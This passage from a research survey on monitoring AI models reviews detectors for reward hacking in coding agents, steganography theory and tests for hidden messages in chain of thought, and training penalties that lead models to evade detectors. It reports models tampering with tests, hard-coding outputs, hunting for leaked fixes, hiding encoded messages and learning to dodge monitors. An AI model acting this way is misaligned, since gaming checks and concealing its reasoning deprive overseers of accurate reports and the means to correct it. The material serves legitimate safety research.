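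File features alone did nearly as well, so most of these shortcuts were visible in the code. Activations are more useful for stopping an exploit before the model finishes. Three-quarters of the way through the final round of writing, the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.902 for a self-report probe.

The detectors' accuracy depends on whether their training data included similar exploits. Detectors trained without certain kinds of shortcut still recognized shortcuts inside the solution, with an AUROC of 0.99, but reached only 0.76 to 0.82 on test tampering. On another benchmark with a planted trap, the detector version that had done best in the original validation fell to 0.634, while a version that combined the tokens differently reached 0.917. A developer therefore needs labelled examples from a new setting to find out whether a detector works there.

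### Telling an exploit from the model that wrote it

A monitor can also learn to recognize the wrong thing. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) describes a monitor built from two versions of a model, one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express activations as features of which only a few are active at once, supplied the input to a classifier. The classifier learned to tell from these features which version had written each token. The monitor averages the classifier's estimates over tokens and layers and raises an alarm when the average reaches 0.5.

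The researchers did not train this classifier on labels showing whether individual responses were exploits. It could have done well in training by recognizing the style or subject matter of the two sets of fine-tuning data. So they tested it on new versions of the models, trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacking examples, and compared the responses it flagged with GPT-4o's judgments. The F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 across three model families. This suggests that the classifier responds to exploits, although GPT-4o's judgments are less certain evidence than a test that closes the loophole.

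The timing of the signal differed between models. In Llama, it was strongest early in the reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it grew towards the end. In Falcon, it rose late when few training examples were hacks and was spread more evenly through the reasoning when many were. A monitor that checks only the start of the reasoning might therefore work for Llama but miss exploits by Qwen.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gives the model the same solution to assess throughout training and reads its activations before it answers. Because the input is fixed, a change in the activations cannot come from the model writing a different exploit. The method tracks changes in how the model assesses solutions, but does not establish whether the model exploited the grader in a particular run.

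### Does the model represent the exploit as a shortcut?

The success of activation monitors raises the possibility that models represent an intention to cheat, and that a probe can read it. Wu and Tang tested a version of this idea without using any code to build the probe. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday subjects, in which one sentence described taking an illegitimate shortcut and the other was as similar as possible without it. They then averaged the difference in activations over 60 of the pairs,

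d = (1/60) · Σ (h_shortcut − h_other),

and measured how far the activations during each coding run pointed in the direction d. The other 20 pairs served as a check.

This score separated test rewriting from other runs with an AUROC of 0.97. Directions for wordiness, formality and code style reached only 0.51 to 0.57, so a general change in style does not explain the result. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated followed the exploits less closely than the shortcut direction did. Wu and Tang take this as a sign that the models represented the exploit mainly as a shortcut rather than as deliberate deception.

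*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses similar averaged differences to monitor coding agents. It finds that adjusting activations along directions found in coding tasks also reduces reward hacking in tasks written in ordinary language, so the representation is at least partly shared between different kinds of exploit.

Neither result shows that a model has an intention in the human sense. A direction that responds to text about shortcuts may also respond when a model considers an exploit and rejects it, or when it reads someone else's exploit. The signal could also be missing during a real exploit, for example if a model has learned to put a minus sign before every answer and does so by habit, without activations that resemble the idea of a shortcut. It could also be missing if the model mistakes an exploit for a legitimate solution.

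### Loopholes that nobody planted

Nearly all these results come from loopholes that researchers planted, described in the prompt or encouraged the model to use. Loopholes also occur naturally. *Incident-Arena* reports that an agent used an unplanned flaw in an early version of a task to run its own code on the grading machine. Wang, Joshi and colleagues mention two other cases. An AI system from the company Sakana AI appeared to speed up programs 100-fold by bypassing the correctness check, and Claude Sonnet 4 looked up later versions of a software project that contained the fix it was supposed to write.

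Close reading of the chain of thought was enough to reveal the exploit in both of those cases. Researchers are less likely to find exploits that leave no sign in the text, so the known natural cases probably overrepresent exploits that are easy to detect. They are weak evidence of how common implicit exploits are.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) is the most systematic study of behaviour that researchers did not plant. It tested current coding models on 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects. Gui had removed all later versions of the code and blocked the network, so there was no answer to find, but nearly every model searched for one. The models typically started with honest work and turned to the project's history when they got stuck. Some then searched its internal storage for deleted versions, and after that looked elsewhere on the machine for newer copies.

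A test that changes the hint or closes the loophole would have labelled none of these runs as exploits, because nothing leaked. Gui instead classified the commands that the models ran, but a command's purpose can be ambiguous. For example, one category covers commands that list installed software packages, but one of the tasks was to repair a script that could not link to a library, and an honest engineer might list the installed libraries to do that. Gui also counts a fix remembered from training as honest, though such a fix, like an exploit, requires little new reasoning and might get a high TRACE score.

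Harder problems seem to encourage exploits. Gui found few exploit attempts on easy problems, and one of the two models Wu and Tang trained never went back to rewriting its tests when the problems were easier. The other did, but it also solved fewer of the easier problems. Monitoring may therefore be most valuable on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, where it rarely succeeds honestly.

Opportunity also affects how often a model takes shortcuts. After Jiang and colleagues removed the prompt wording that had encouraged shortcuts, the model took one in 0.9% of 4,000 runs when the tests were read-only and in 19.5% of 3,040 runs when it could edit them. The prompt for the editable tests still gave passing them as the only goal and allowed the model to edit them, so the 19.5% figure does not measure how often a model would tamper with tests that its user wants to keep.

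The detectors transferred fairly well to these runs. At the threshold that gave 1% false positives on the original test data, the activation monitor caught 73% of the 37 shortcuts in the read-only runs and flagged about 4 of the 3,963 honest runs. About 87% of its alarms were correct, even though shortcuts were rare. In the runs with editable tests, it caught 82% of shortcuts, but its false positive rate rose to 3%.

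The logic questions used to test Gradient Fingerprint also contain a natural loophole, because a model can pass a multiple-choice question by guessing. Here GPT-5 labeled the responses by judging whether the reasoning supported the correct answer. These labels count an honest mistake that happens to lead to the right choice as reward hacking. The F1 of about 80% is therefore stronger evidence that the method finds unsound reasoning than that it finds exploitation.

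Before a developer can check the labels by closing a natural loophole, someone has to find it, and a detector can help. Wang, Joshi and colleagues grouped passing answers by their TRACE scores and asked a language model to compare the two groups. The language model found the leaked answers in the problem numbers, but it did not find them when the groups were based on the chain-of-thought monitor. A developer could then replace the suspected leak with a wrong answer, rerun the model being tested, and see whether it still passes. The search worked for one planted leak that followed the same pattern throughout the affected data, and the researchers expect natural loopholes to be harder to extract.

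## Testing text for hidden messages

Monitoring a model's chain of thought relies on the assumption that the monitor can find everything the text conveys. A sender can break this assumption by picking a normal-looking text that encodes a hidden message, like the earlier e-mail about lunch that mapped to the number 11 under a secret rule.

A tester who does not know the rule cannot compute the score, so they must look for another difference between texts that contain hidden messages and ordinary texts.

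### When selection leaves no trace

Researchers often describe the problem as two prisoners planning an escape by letter while a warden reads everything they write. The warden wants to know whether the letters contain hidden messages, even without being able to read them. According to Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, Cachin was the first to define security against such a warden in terms of information theory, in 1998. Let P be the distribution of ordinary texts and Q the distribution of message-bearing texts, as they appear to someone without the key. Cachin measures security by

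KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

The divergence here takes the ordinary distribution first, the reverse of the order in earlier sections, but in either order it is zero exactly when P and Q are identical. Every text then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so any detector flags message-bearing and ordinary texts at the same rate, however much computing power or data it has. If the divergence is small but positive, Pinsker's inequality limits the detector's advantage, as before.

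Selecting text for a hidden message can leave the distribution of text unchanged. Suppose someone writes to a friend every day, and the note reads "See you at noon" half the time and "See you at twelve" the other half. The two have privately tossed a coin for each day and kept a list of the results. To send a 1, the sender writes "noon" on a heads day and "twelve" on a tails day. To send a 0, the sender does the reverse. The warden has not seen the list, so each sentence still has a probability of one half, whatever the message. The divergence is zero, although the sender chose every note for what it encodes.

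The friends can safely use each coin toss for only one note. If they reused one toss for ten days and sent a 1 each day, the warden would see the same sentence ten times in a row, which would happen by chance only once in 512 times.

The choice must also preserve the usual frequencies. If the sender ordinarily writes "noon" 75% of the time, the same scheme reduces this to 50%. The divergence is then 0.75 · ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 · ln(0.25/0.5), or 0.13 nats per note. About 35 notes would give the warden an 80% chance of detecting the change at a 1% false positive rate.

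The lunch rule avoids this problem because it divides ordinary e-mails into 16 groups with equal total probability. If the number to be sent looks random to the warden, all 16 groups are equally likely, so averaging over them gives the original distribution. Only someone who knows both the rule and the number would see a different distribution.

Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved a general result of this kind for wardens with limited computing time in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002). In one version, a short shared key replaces the list of coin tosses. The sender encrypts the message so that it looks like random bits, then selects texts that match those bits. They showed that anyone who could detect the selection could also tell the encrypted message from random bits, with the same advantage over guessing and only slightly more computing time. So if the encryption is sound, no practical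 detector exists, even if the warden can sample ordinary texts freely and choose the hidden messages.

The theorem relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. In a later journal version, Hopper and colleagues show that secure steganography requires these functions and the ability to sample from ordinary communication.

A sender can hide more than very short messages and still have perfect security. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) shows that under Cachin's condition, the most information a sender can hide in each text equals the entropy of the source, a measure of how unpredictable ordinary texts are. In the example with equally common sentences, the limit is one bit per note. If "noon" appears in three of every four notes, the limit is 0.81 bits.

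### Imperfect sampling and rounding

Hopper and colleagues assume a perfect source of ordinary texts in their proofs and call this source the weakest point of their constructions. The sender must draw each text independently, which a person may not be able to do. Someone who has rejected five e-mails about lunch may write a sixth that is longer or odder than usual, and a warden who knows the sender's habits could notice.

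A language model can produce independent drafts and give the probability of every possible next token. Yan and colleagues compare six hiding methods with security proofs, four of which leave the model's probabilities unchanged at every step. But these proofs cover only how text that carries a message compares with the same model's ordinary output. If the sender usually writes without a model, the text may still look out of place, so the warden may get the best evidence by comparing it with the sender's earlier letters.

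Software can also depart slightly from the distribution in the proof, because computers store probabilities with limited precision. Suppose a program divides the range from 0 to 1 into 65,536 steps, and a token has a probability of one in a million. The token never appears if the program rounds its probability down to zero, and appears about 15 times as often as it should if the program rounds up to one step.

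*Breaking the "Provable Security"* (Cao, Wang and Hu, 2026) introduces a test for vanishing tokens, and *STEALTH* (Fleshman, 2026) applies it to several kinds of text. The warden uses the sender's model to compute the probability of each token in its context, counts the tokens below a very low threshold, and compares the count with the number expected from ordinary sampling. The difference, in standard deviations, is a z-score that is positive when there are too few rare tokens and negative when there are too many.

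| Source of the text | Below 1 in 66,000 | Below 1 in 17 million | Below 1 in 4.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, common software | 3.7 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| Hidden messages, 32-bit precision | −1.9 | −2.1 | 0.4 |
| Hidden messages, 16-bit precision | −1.0 | −1.7 | −18.5 |
| Hidden messages, 12-bit precision | −8.3 | −56.4 | −385.2 |

All three hidden-message rows use the same older hiding method. At low precision, it produced far too many rare tokens, probably because it rounded small probabilities up. A warden should therefore look for both an excess and a shortage of rare tokens.

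The test also raised an alarm on text with no hidden message, because the software's ordinary sampling function has its own rounding error and draws too few of the rarest tokens. The warden therefore needs to know what ordinary software produces, as well as the model's probabilities.

The test is of little use on a single message because rare tokens appear so seldom. Fleshman used about 880,000 tokens of ordinary text, in which honest sampling should produce about 74 tokens below the middle threshold. If none appeared, the z-score would be 8.6. To reach a z-score of 3, the warden would need about 107,000 tokens of text, roughly the length of a novel, even if none of them were rare.

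More general detectors did poorly even on the 12-bit version. A classifier that used only the text had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.59, depending on which model wrote the text. A detector that also used the sender's model reached at most 0.67. Better classifiers may be possible, since detection researchers have been slow to take up large language models. Yan and colleagues review 60 detection methods and list only five that researchers could adapt to these models.

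### The square-root law

As with pooled answers, the divergences of independent messages add up. Fleshman describes one way a warden can use this. Some hiding methods require the sender to run the model at unusually high numerical precision, which slightly changes its probabilities. A warden with copies of the model at normal and high precision can check which copy makes each message more likely, and add up the evidence until the difference is clear.

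This accumulation limits a sender who imitates ordinary text imperfectly. For example, the sender who usually writes "noon" in three quarters of notes writes it in only half of those that carry a hidden bit. If a share r of the notes carry one, and the friend knows which, the overall frequency of "noon" falls by 0.25r and the divergence per note is approximately r²/6. Halving r divides the divergence per note by four, so the sender can write four times as many notes at the same total divergence.

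| Notes sent | Share carrying a bit | Hidden bits | Total divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 5% | 20 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.17 |

In every row, Pinsker's inequality limits the warden's edge to about 0.29. The number of hidden bits grows only as the square root of the number of notes. If the sender had kept hiding bits in 10% of 10,000 notes, the total divergence would have been about 16 nats, and detection would have been almost certain.

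This is the square-root law of steganography. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives the example of a cover four times as large as another, which can hold a message twice as long at the same risk of detection. The larger cover therefore carries half as much per unit of size. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) gives a slightly higher limit for typical systems that alter an existing text or file. The sender can safely change about √n of n symbols, which is enough to hide about √n · log n bits.

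The law does not apply to every scheme. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) notes that it depends on restrictive assumptions, and that in some models the hidden message can grow in proportion to n. The coin example with equally common sentences shows why. Each note has zero divergence, so the total stays at zero however many notes are collected. Collecting more text therefore helps detect a flawed scheme, but a long record without an alarm does not rule out a perfect one.

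### Comparing two readers

All these tests require a distribution of ordinary text, which may not be available for a model's chain of thought. To collect ordinary reasoning, a developer would have to know which reasoning contains nothing hidden, and reasoning styles differ between models. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing how a text affects its readers instead. If a text contains a hidden message, a reader who can decode it should gain more from the text than a reader of similar ability who cannot.

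Their measure involves two readers. The Receiver is the model suspected of understanding the code, and the Sentinel is a trusted model that does not know it. The monitor gives both of them a task with known answers, once with the text and once without, and scores the results. Let I be a reader's average score with the text minus its average score without it. The steganographic gap is

gap = I_Receiver − I_Sentinel,

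and the normalized gap divides this by the Receiver's gain:

normalized gap = 1 − I_Sentinel / I_Receiver.

Suppose both readers answer 50% of questions correctly without the text. With it, the Receiver answers 90% correctly and the Sentinel 60%. Their gains are 40 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing that by the Receiver's gain gives a normalized gap of 0.75, which means three-quarters of the text's value to the Receiver is unavailable to the Sentinel. The formal definition uses the best score that any reader of each kind could achieve, which Anwar and colleagues estimate by prompting a model.

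The measure can work even when Cachin's divergence is zero, because the Receiver's answers can reveal a hidden message that is undetectable from the wording. A single hidden bit can produce a large gap if it determines the answer to the task, while a long hidden message irrelevant to the task produces no gap.

### What the experiments found

Anwar and colleagues created the hidden content themselves because current models have only limited ability to produce it. In the simplest experiment, Qwen2.5-14B wrote reasoning for school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and a puzzle about tracking a coin through a series of flips. The Receiver got the original reasoning, while the Sentinel, a copy of the same model, got a version with some of the words in a simple cipher. As the share of enciphered words rose from none to all, the normalized gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1.

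A weaker Sentinel, Qwen2.5-3B, produced negative gaps when few words were in cipher, because it was worse at the tasks on its own and so gained more from reading the reasoning. A difference in ability can therefore hide a small amount of steganography.

In another experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to teach models to solve the coin puzzle with codewords in place of "heads" and "tails". One model learned two codewords, another learned four, and a third learned none. With the four-codeword model as the Receiver, the normalized gap was 0.92 when the Sentinel was the model without codewords and 0.29 when it was the two-codeword model. With the two-codeword model as the Receiver and the model without codewords as the Sentinel, the gap was 0.70. It was about zero when the same model filled both roles. The Sentinel was missing two codewords in both the 0.29 and the 0.70 cases,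 so the number of unknown codewords does not determine the gap.

A more realistic experiment used GPT-4.1, fine-tuned to write its reasoning in a cipher while it inserted a backdoor into a program. The readers had to use the reasoning to recover the secret input that triggered the backdoor. The gap grew as the number of training examples increased from 2,000 to 6,000. GPT-4.1 Sentinels showed smaller gaps than GPT-5 ones, so a newer model is not always the better Sentinel. The gaps may have been smaller because the GPT-4.1 Sentinels came from the same family as the Receiver and could partly read the cipher.

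Whether a test detects a hidden message can depend on the task. In one test, the cipher changed letters but not digits, so both readers could still use the numbers to answer mathematics questions. The gap was near zero, and a monitor that used only this task would have found nothing hidden. The same cipher produced a large gap when the task was to find out whether the reasoning mentioned being evaluated.

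The measure also does not detect information that is indirect but readable by anyone. The researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications and then decide on them, using data in which the applicant's nationality determined the outcome. The model learned to write negative summaries for one nationality and positive ones for the other, without naming either. The trained model and an untrained Sentinel both predicted the decision from these summaries with 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. Any capable reader could pick up the tone. A developer would need a different test to find the bias.

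### What the monitor needs

The monitor must be able to intercept the text and give it to both readers. It must also run the Receiver repeatedly, with and without the text, in a controlled setting where the Receiver's actions can do no harm. A developer can do this with its own model's reasoning, but someone who intercepts an e-mail between two people usually cannot.

The monitor also needs a Sentinel of comparable ability and a task that depends on the hidden content. Anwar and colleagues suggest a set of tasks that covers known threats. The measure detects only effects that appear during the test, so it would miss an instruction that the Receiver acts on months later.

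Measuring a gap takes many examples. If all four average scores are near 50% and their errors are independent, the monitor needs about 1,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point gap at a 1% false positive rate. Using the same questions for both readers may reduce this number, but the result still describes a set of texts, not any individual text.

A positive gap can appear even when the text contains no hidden message, because the Sentinel may be less capable or the monitor may have prompted it badly. Comparing several strong Sentinels makes these explanations less likely, as does giving the Sentinel more time to reason. In the coin puzzle, longer reasoning reduced the gap, and the Sentinel worked out the codewords more often.

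The Receiver can also hide a real gap by deliberately doing badly on the task. Anwar and colleagues argue, but did not test, that the Receiver would have to match the Sentinel's performance to avoid suspicion, which is harder if it does not know which Sentinel the monitor uses. Their experiments show that the gap responds to hidden content that researchers planted, but do not give a false positive rate for ordinary reasoning.

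### Paraphrasing

A defender can also disrupt hidden messages without detecting them, by having a trusted model reword every text before it reaches the reader. If the lunch e-mail's number depends on its exact wording, rewording changes the number at random, and the friend reads the intended one only one time in sixteen. Hopper and colleagues recount that censors in the Second World War did something similar, sometimes deleting innocent-looking sentences at random.

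Rewording every text to remove hidden messages can damage honest ones. It can remove a necessary step from an argument, and it is unsuitable for quotations or computer code, where the exact wording matters. It also requires a second model to process all the traffic. Even then, removal isn't guaranteed, because a message carried by the meaning survives. If recommending one restaurant means "yes" and another means "no", a faithful paraphrase preserves the answer. Hopper and colleagues also proved that hidden messages can survive a warden with limited power to alter them.

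Anwar and colleagues describe a paraphrasing test that Anthropic has used. The company collects reasoning from a model after reinforcement learning and has another model paraphrase it. It then fine-tunes one copy of the original base model on the reasoning and another on the paraphrases. If the copy trained on the original reasoning does better, the wording may have carried hidden information, or the paraphrases may have lost legitimate steps. If the copies do equally well, the reasoning may still contain a code that survived paraphrasing or that the base model failed to learn.

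Paraphrasing can also expose a code rather than destroy it. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to reword reasoning from the four-codeword coin model, rewarding it for a low steganographic gap and penalizing it when the Receiver's answer changed. The paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap, mainly by making the reasoning more useful to the Sentinel. A paraphraser trained only to preserve the task reward and the answer reduced it much less. Training the paraphraser to lower the gap requires access to the Receiver, and the researchers tested this method only on this simple code.

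### What current models can do

Strange wording in a model's reasoning is weak evidence of a hidden message. Anwar and colleagues reproduce an odd passage from OpenAI's o3 and say it could be an attempt at encoded reasoning or a harmless quirk. When they wrote in April 2026, Anthropic was the only leading developer that had published evaluations meant to rule out encoded reasoning.

Researchers know more about what models do when told to hide something. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash to hide short messages in ordinary answers. They collected 2,400 answers from each model and used a program, given the intended message, to check whether each answer encoded it.

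In 706 answers, the program found the message in a pattern that the instructions had not explicitly requested. Gemini wrote 675 of these answers, Claude 23 and GPT 8. The matches are unlikely to be due to chance, because the program found none when the researchers paired 1,500 texts with unrelated messages. The program missed these patterns at first, and the researchers added them after examining the answers. A detector built only for the expected form of a code would also have missed them.

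Models also differed in how well they read the messages. Given the same 158 texts, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT 19 and Claude 1. On a separate set of 72 texts, explaining where to look raised Claude's total from 5 to 57 and GPT's from 16 to 30. A Sentinel may therefore miss a message more for lack of instructions than for lack of ability.

Recovery rates can overstate how accurately a model reads a hidden message. Tailor and colleagues edited 58 texts to change one character of the message hidden in each. Gemini still gave the original message for 44 of them and the changed one for only 4, probably because it was guessing a plausible word from partial evidence.

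## Penalizing the optimizer for the fingerprint

A developer who can detect an exploit will usually want to train the model not to use it. The simplest way is to subtract reward whenever the detector raises an alarm. This turns training into an adaptive optimizer against the detector. If the alarms stop, the developer has to find out whether the model has stopped using the exploit or has only stopped leaving its fingerprint.

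### Why fewer alarms prove little

The detector may raise few alarms whether or not the penalty works. If the penalty works, the exploit stops and the model solves its tasks honestly. But the exploit may instead continue in a form the detector doesn't recognize, or training may fail and leave a model that neither cheats nor solves anything, for example because it refuses every request.

Let e be the share of answers that use the exploit, t the detector's true positive rate and f its false positive rate. The share of answers it flags is

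e·t + (1 − e)·f.

Suppose 40% of answers use the exploit before the penalty, and the detector catches 95% of them with a false positive rate of 1%, so it flags 39% of all answers. After the model is trained with the penalty, the detector flags 2%. The exploit may have fallen to 1% of answers while the detector kept working. But the detector would also flag 2% if 40% of answers still used the exploit and it caught only 3.5% of them.

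A held-out detector that still catches 90% of exploits and has the same false positive rate would flag 2% of answers in the first case and 37% in the second. But training may have made the held-out detector less sensitive too. Counterfactual tests, such as the swapped hints and repaired graders described earlier, avoid this problem because they measure e directly.

| Outcome | Alarms from the penalized detector | Alarms from a held-out detector | Exploits found by counterfactual tests | Honest successes |
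|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exploit stops | Few | Few | Few | Many |
| The exploit continues without its trace | Few | Many, unless it has the same blind spot | Many | Often few |
| Training fails | Few | Few | Few | Few |

A penalty can also be too weak to change anything. This is easier to notice, because the alarms continue.

### Penalizing a detector that reads text

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues penalized a model during reinforcement learning when a second model, the monitor, found a plan to cheat in the first model's chain of thought. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, report that the chain of thought changed to avoid triggering the monitor. Baker and colleagues used the true labels only for evaluation, so they could check whether the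 model cheated without relying on the monitor.

Jiang and colleagues saw the same outcome with a much simpler detector, and measured it with a held-out one. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with tests that it could read but not edit, using a prompt that permitted shortcuts. The reward was

R − λψ,

where R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, ψ is the detector's score from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one experiment, the detector used only word frequencies and λ was 10.

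By step 240, this detector's AUROC on the model's passing programs had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, so it usually rated a shortcut as less suspicious than an honest program. Shortcuts again made up 46% of the passing programs in training. The word-frequency detector scored 339 of 344 shortcuts below 0.5. HackTrace's activation-based detector, which the penalty did not use, flagged 96% of them. A developer relying on the word-frequency detector at a threshold of 0.5 would have seen five alarms and concluded that the penalty had worked.

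One explanation is that the exploit did not depend on the trace. A program can hard-code the expected outputs without using any particular wording, so training could remove the wording and keep the exploit. A detector that used 22 features of the finished files worked much better as a penalty. After 240 steps, its AUROC was 0.98 and the cheating share was 1.2%. But when the penalty used only the seven of those features that describe hard-coded values and similar signs in the solution, the cheating share was 10.5% at step 120. A model may therefore still evade a penalty based on a trace that seems closely tied to the exploit.

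### When cheating stops paying

Even a detector that the model cannot evade will fail if the penalty is too small. Suppose an exploit always passes the grader, while an honest attempt passes with probability p. If passing earns 1 and each alarm costs λ, an exploit earns 1 − λt on average and an honest attempt earns p − λf. Honest work pays better only if

λ·(t − f) > 1 − p.

A larger penalty can compensate for a less accurate detector or a lower rate of honest success. But no penalty is large enough if training reduces t, the rate at which the detector flags exploits, to f, the rate at which it flags honest attempts. For a detector with graded scores, t and f are the average scores of exploits and honest attempts.

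Jiang and colleagues varied λ while training on a mixture of ordinary problems and problems with wrong visible tests, which only a shortcut could pass. They compared HackTrace's activation-based detector with the self-report probe described earlier, using 16 runs for each penalized setting. The table shows results on 60 new problems with correct tests. In cells with two numbers, the first is for the activation-based detector and the second is for the self-report probe.

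| λ | t − f needed if p is 10% | Cheating among passing programs | Honest passes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | – | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.8, which is impossible | 81.3% / 52.5% | 9.5% / 17.3% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 29.8% / 38.8% | 23.1% / 20.7% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 2.7% / 4.4% | 27.4% / 28.5% |

With λ = 0.5, cheating would still score higher than honest attempts, even with a perfect detector, unless the model honestly solved more than half of the problems. On the problems that only a shortcut could pass, p is zero, so even λ = 1 would not make honest attempts score higher. These comparisons explain most of the pattern without assuming that the model evaded either detector.

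Across all the settings with λ of 2 or 10, the activation-based penalty reduced the cheating share from 82–91% to 1–5%. Honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%, so the model was still solving problems. GPT-5.4 labelled the shortcuts, which makes these figures stronger evidence than a fall in the detector's own alarms. But they are not fully independent of the reward, because the detector was trained on GPT-5.4's labels of earlier runs. Some of the honest programs were still wrong, and only 16–19% of attempts were honest and also passed the hidden tests, compared with 3–6% without a penalty.

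The effect of a borderline penalty can take longer to settle. With λ = 1, continued training brought the cheating share to 0.0% under the activation-based penalty by steps 260 to 360, but to 50.9% under the self-report penalty. The strong penalty also reduced cheating in the larger Qwen3-14B, from 95.9% to 4.0% of passing programs. All the runs used the prompt that permitted shortcuts, and none lasted longer than 360 steps.

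A very large λ penalizes honest attempts heavily if the detector raises false alarms. At λ = 10, a 5% false positive rate lowers the average reward for an honest attempt by 0.5, which is more than the model would gain by solving 30% of problems. The model may then get more reward by producing something that neither passes nor raises an alarm.

### How the penalty reaches the model

A detector that reads the model's own activations can affect training in two ways. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate them by taking the gradient of the average penalty. In a simplified form,

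∇E[ψ] = E[ψ · ∇ln π(y | x)] + E[∇ψ],

where x is the prompt, y is the response, π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes it, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The first term makes high-scoring responses less likely. The second lowers the score of a response without changing its text, by changing the activations the model computes for it.

If the developer subtracts the detector's score from the reward and treats the score as a plain number, only the first term remains. If gradients also flow through the detector, training can reduce the penalty directly by shifting the activations. Even without the second term, the activations change as the model learns, so the detector may lose accuracy. Computing the score on a frozen copy of the original model avoids this drift, although the trained model may still learn to write text that the detector misclassifies.

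Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared the two approaches in their grader-exploit environment. They kept the detectors fixed and trained GPT-OSS-20B for 720 steps, twice as long as in their original experiment, with three random seeds for each method. In the reward version, a flagged token received a penalty of 4, and a response with at least 20 strongly flagged tokens lost its 4-point bonus for passing. In the gradient version, the training loss included a penalty on tokens that scored above a threshold.

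After training, the researchers ran the 553 labelled responses from their earlier test through each new model and checked whether the original alarm still detected the exploits.

| Detector and type of penalty | Runs with hacking near zero to step 720 | Known exploits that still set off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Representational Effective Theory, through the reward | 3 of 3 | Nearly all |
| Simple probe, through the reward | 3 of 3 | Nearly all |
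| Representational Effective Theory with a linear output, gradients | 2 of 3 | None |
| Representational Effective Theory, gradients | 0 of 3 | None |
| Simple probe, gradients | 0 of 3 | None |
| Difference of average activations, gradients | 0 of 3 | None |

Hacking returned in ten of the twelve runs with gradient penalties, but the original alarm missed the known exploits in all twelve, so the lack of an alarm did not show whether hacking had returned. The reward version also raised the share of new problems solved without hacking, compared with both the untrained model and the model trained without a penalty. But it failed when the detector was the difference of average activations, which also flagged ordinary text. The reward fell to zero, and the researchers stopped the run at step 90.

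The activations can still contain evidence of the exploit after the alarm stops firing. Under the gradient penalty, one detector still separated hacking tokens from others with an AUROC of at least 0.992, but its scores had shifted below the old alarm threshold. This is probably because a token added nothing to the penalty once its score was below the threshold. A developer could restore the alarm by measuring the new scores on labelled examples and choosing a new threshold, although Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test whether this would make the penalty work again. They also measured the AUROC on old responses, so it does not show how well the detector would catch any exploits the retrained models were writing.

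The penalty can also stop the exploit even when the detector stops working. Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on a number puzzle in which a forbidden file contained the target. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Penalties based on activations suppressed this behaviour within about ten updates, and honest solutions rose to 96–98% of attempts. They measured the exploit by checking whether the model opened the file, so the result did not depend on the detector. A penalty based on a random direction in the activations had no effect, which shows that not just any disturbance to training would have worked.

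When gradients flowed through the detector, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on exploits and on honest behaviour) fell from 0.98 to 0.57 by update 150. Without those gradients, it was 0.87 to 0.90. A new linear probe fitted to the changed activations reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case. The exploit stayed suppressed even when the original detector was nearly useless, but 150 updates may have been too few for the exploit to return. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments, the more effective gradient penalties also kept hacking low for roughly 300 steps before most of them failed.

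Honest success was unusually easy in the number puzzle because the target was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt, and the researchers counted a model that learned this pattern as honest. With p near 1, even a weak penalty would be enough.

Fel and colleagues also isolated the effect of the second gradient term in an experiment on harmful answers. They started with a training method that discouraged harm without using the probe, then added a penalty with gradients through the probe. The probe's AUROC after training fell from 0.82 to 0.67 in one model and from 0.84 to 0.74 in another. In a longer run with gradients, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Newly fitted linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87. Each setting used one random seed.

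### Why the information often comes back

A small linear network shows what happens when a penalty removes information that the task still needs. Fel and colleagues block the direction in which the network represents an unwanted feature and continue training. Immediately afterwards, the network starts to represent the feature in another direction, at a rate of about

‖Pw‖ · β,

where β is the feature's weight in the best linear predictor of the answer, P is the operation that removes the blocked direction, and ‖Pw‖ is the strength with which the output layer reads the remaining directions. If the feature does not help with the task, β is zero and nothing drives its return. If it does help, the pressure to represent it remains until the network finds a replacement or loses the benefit.

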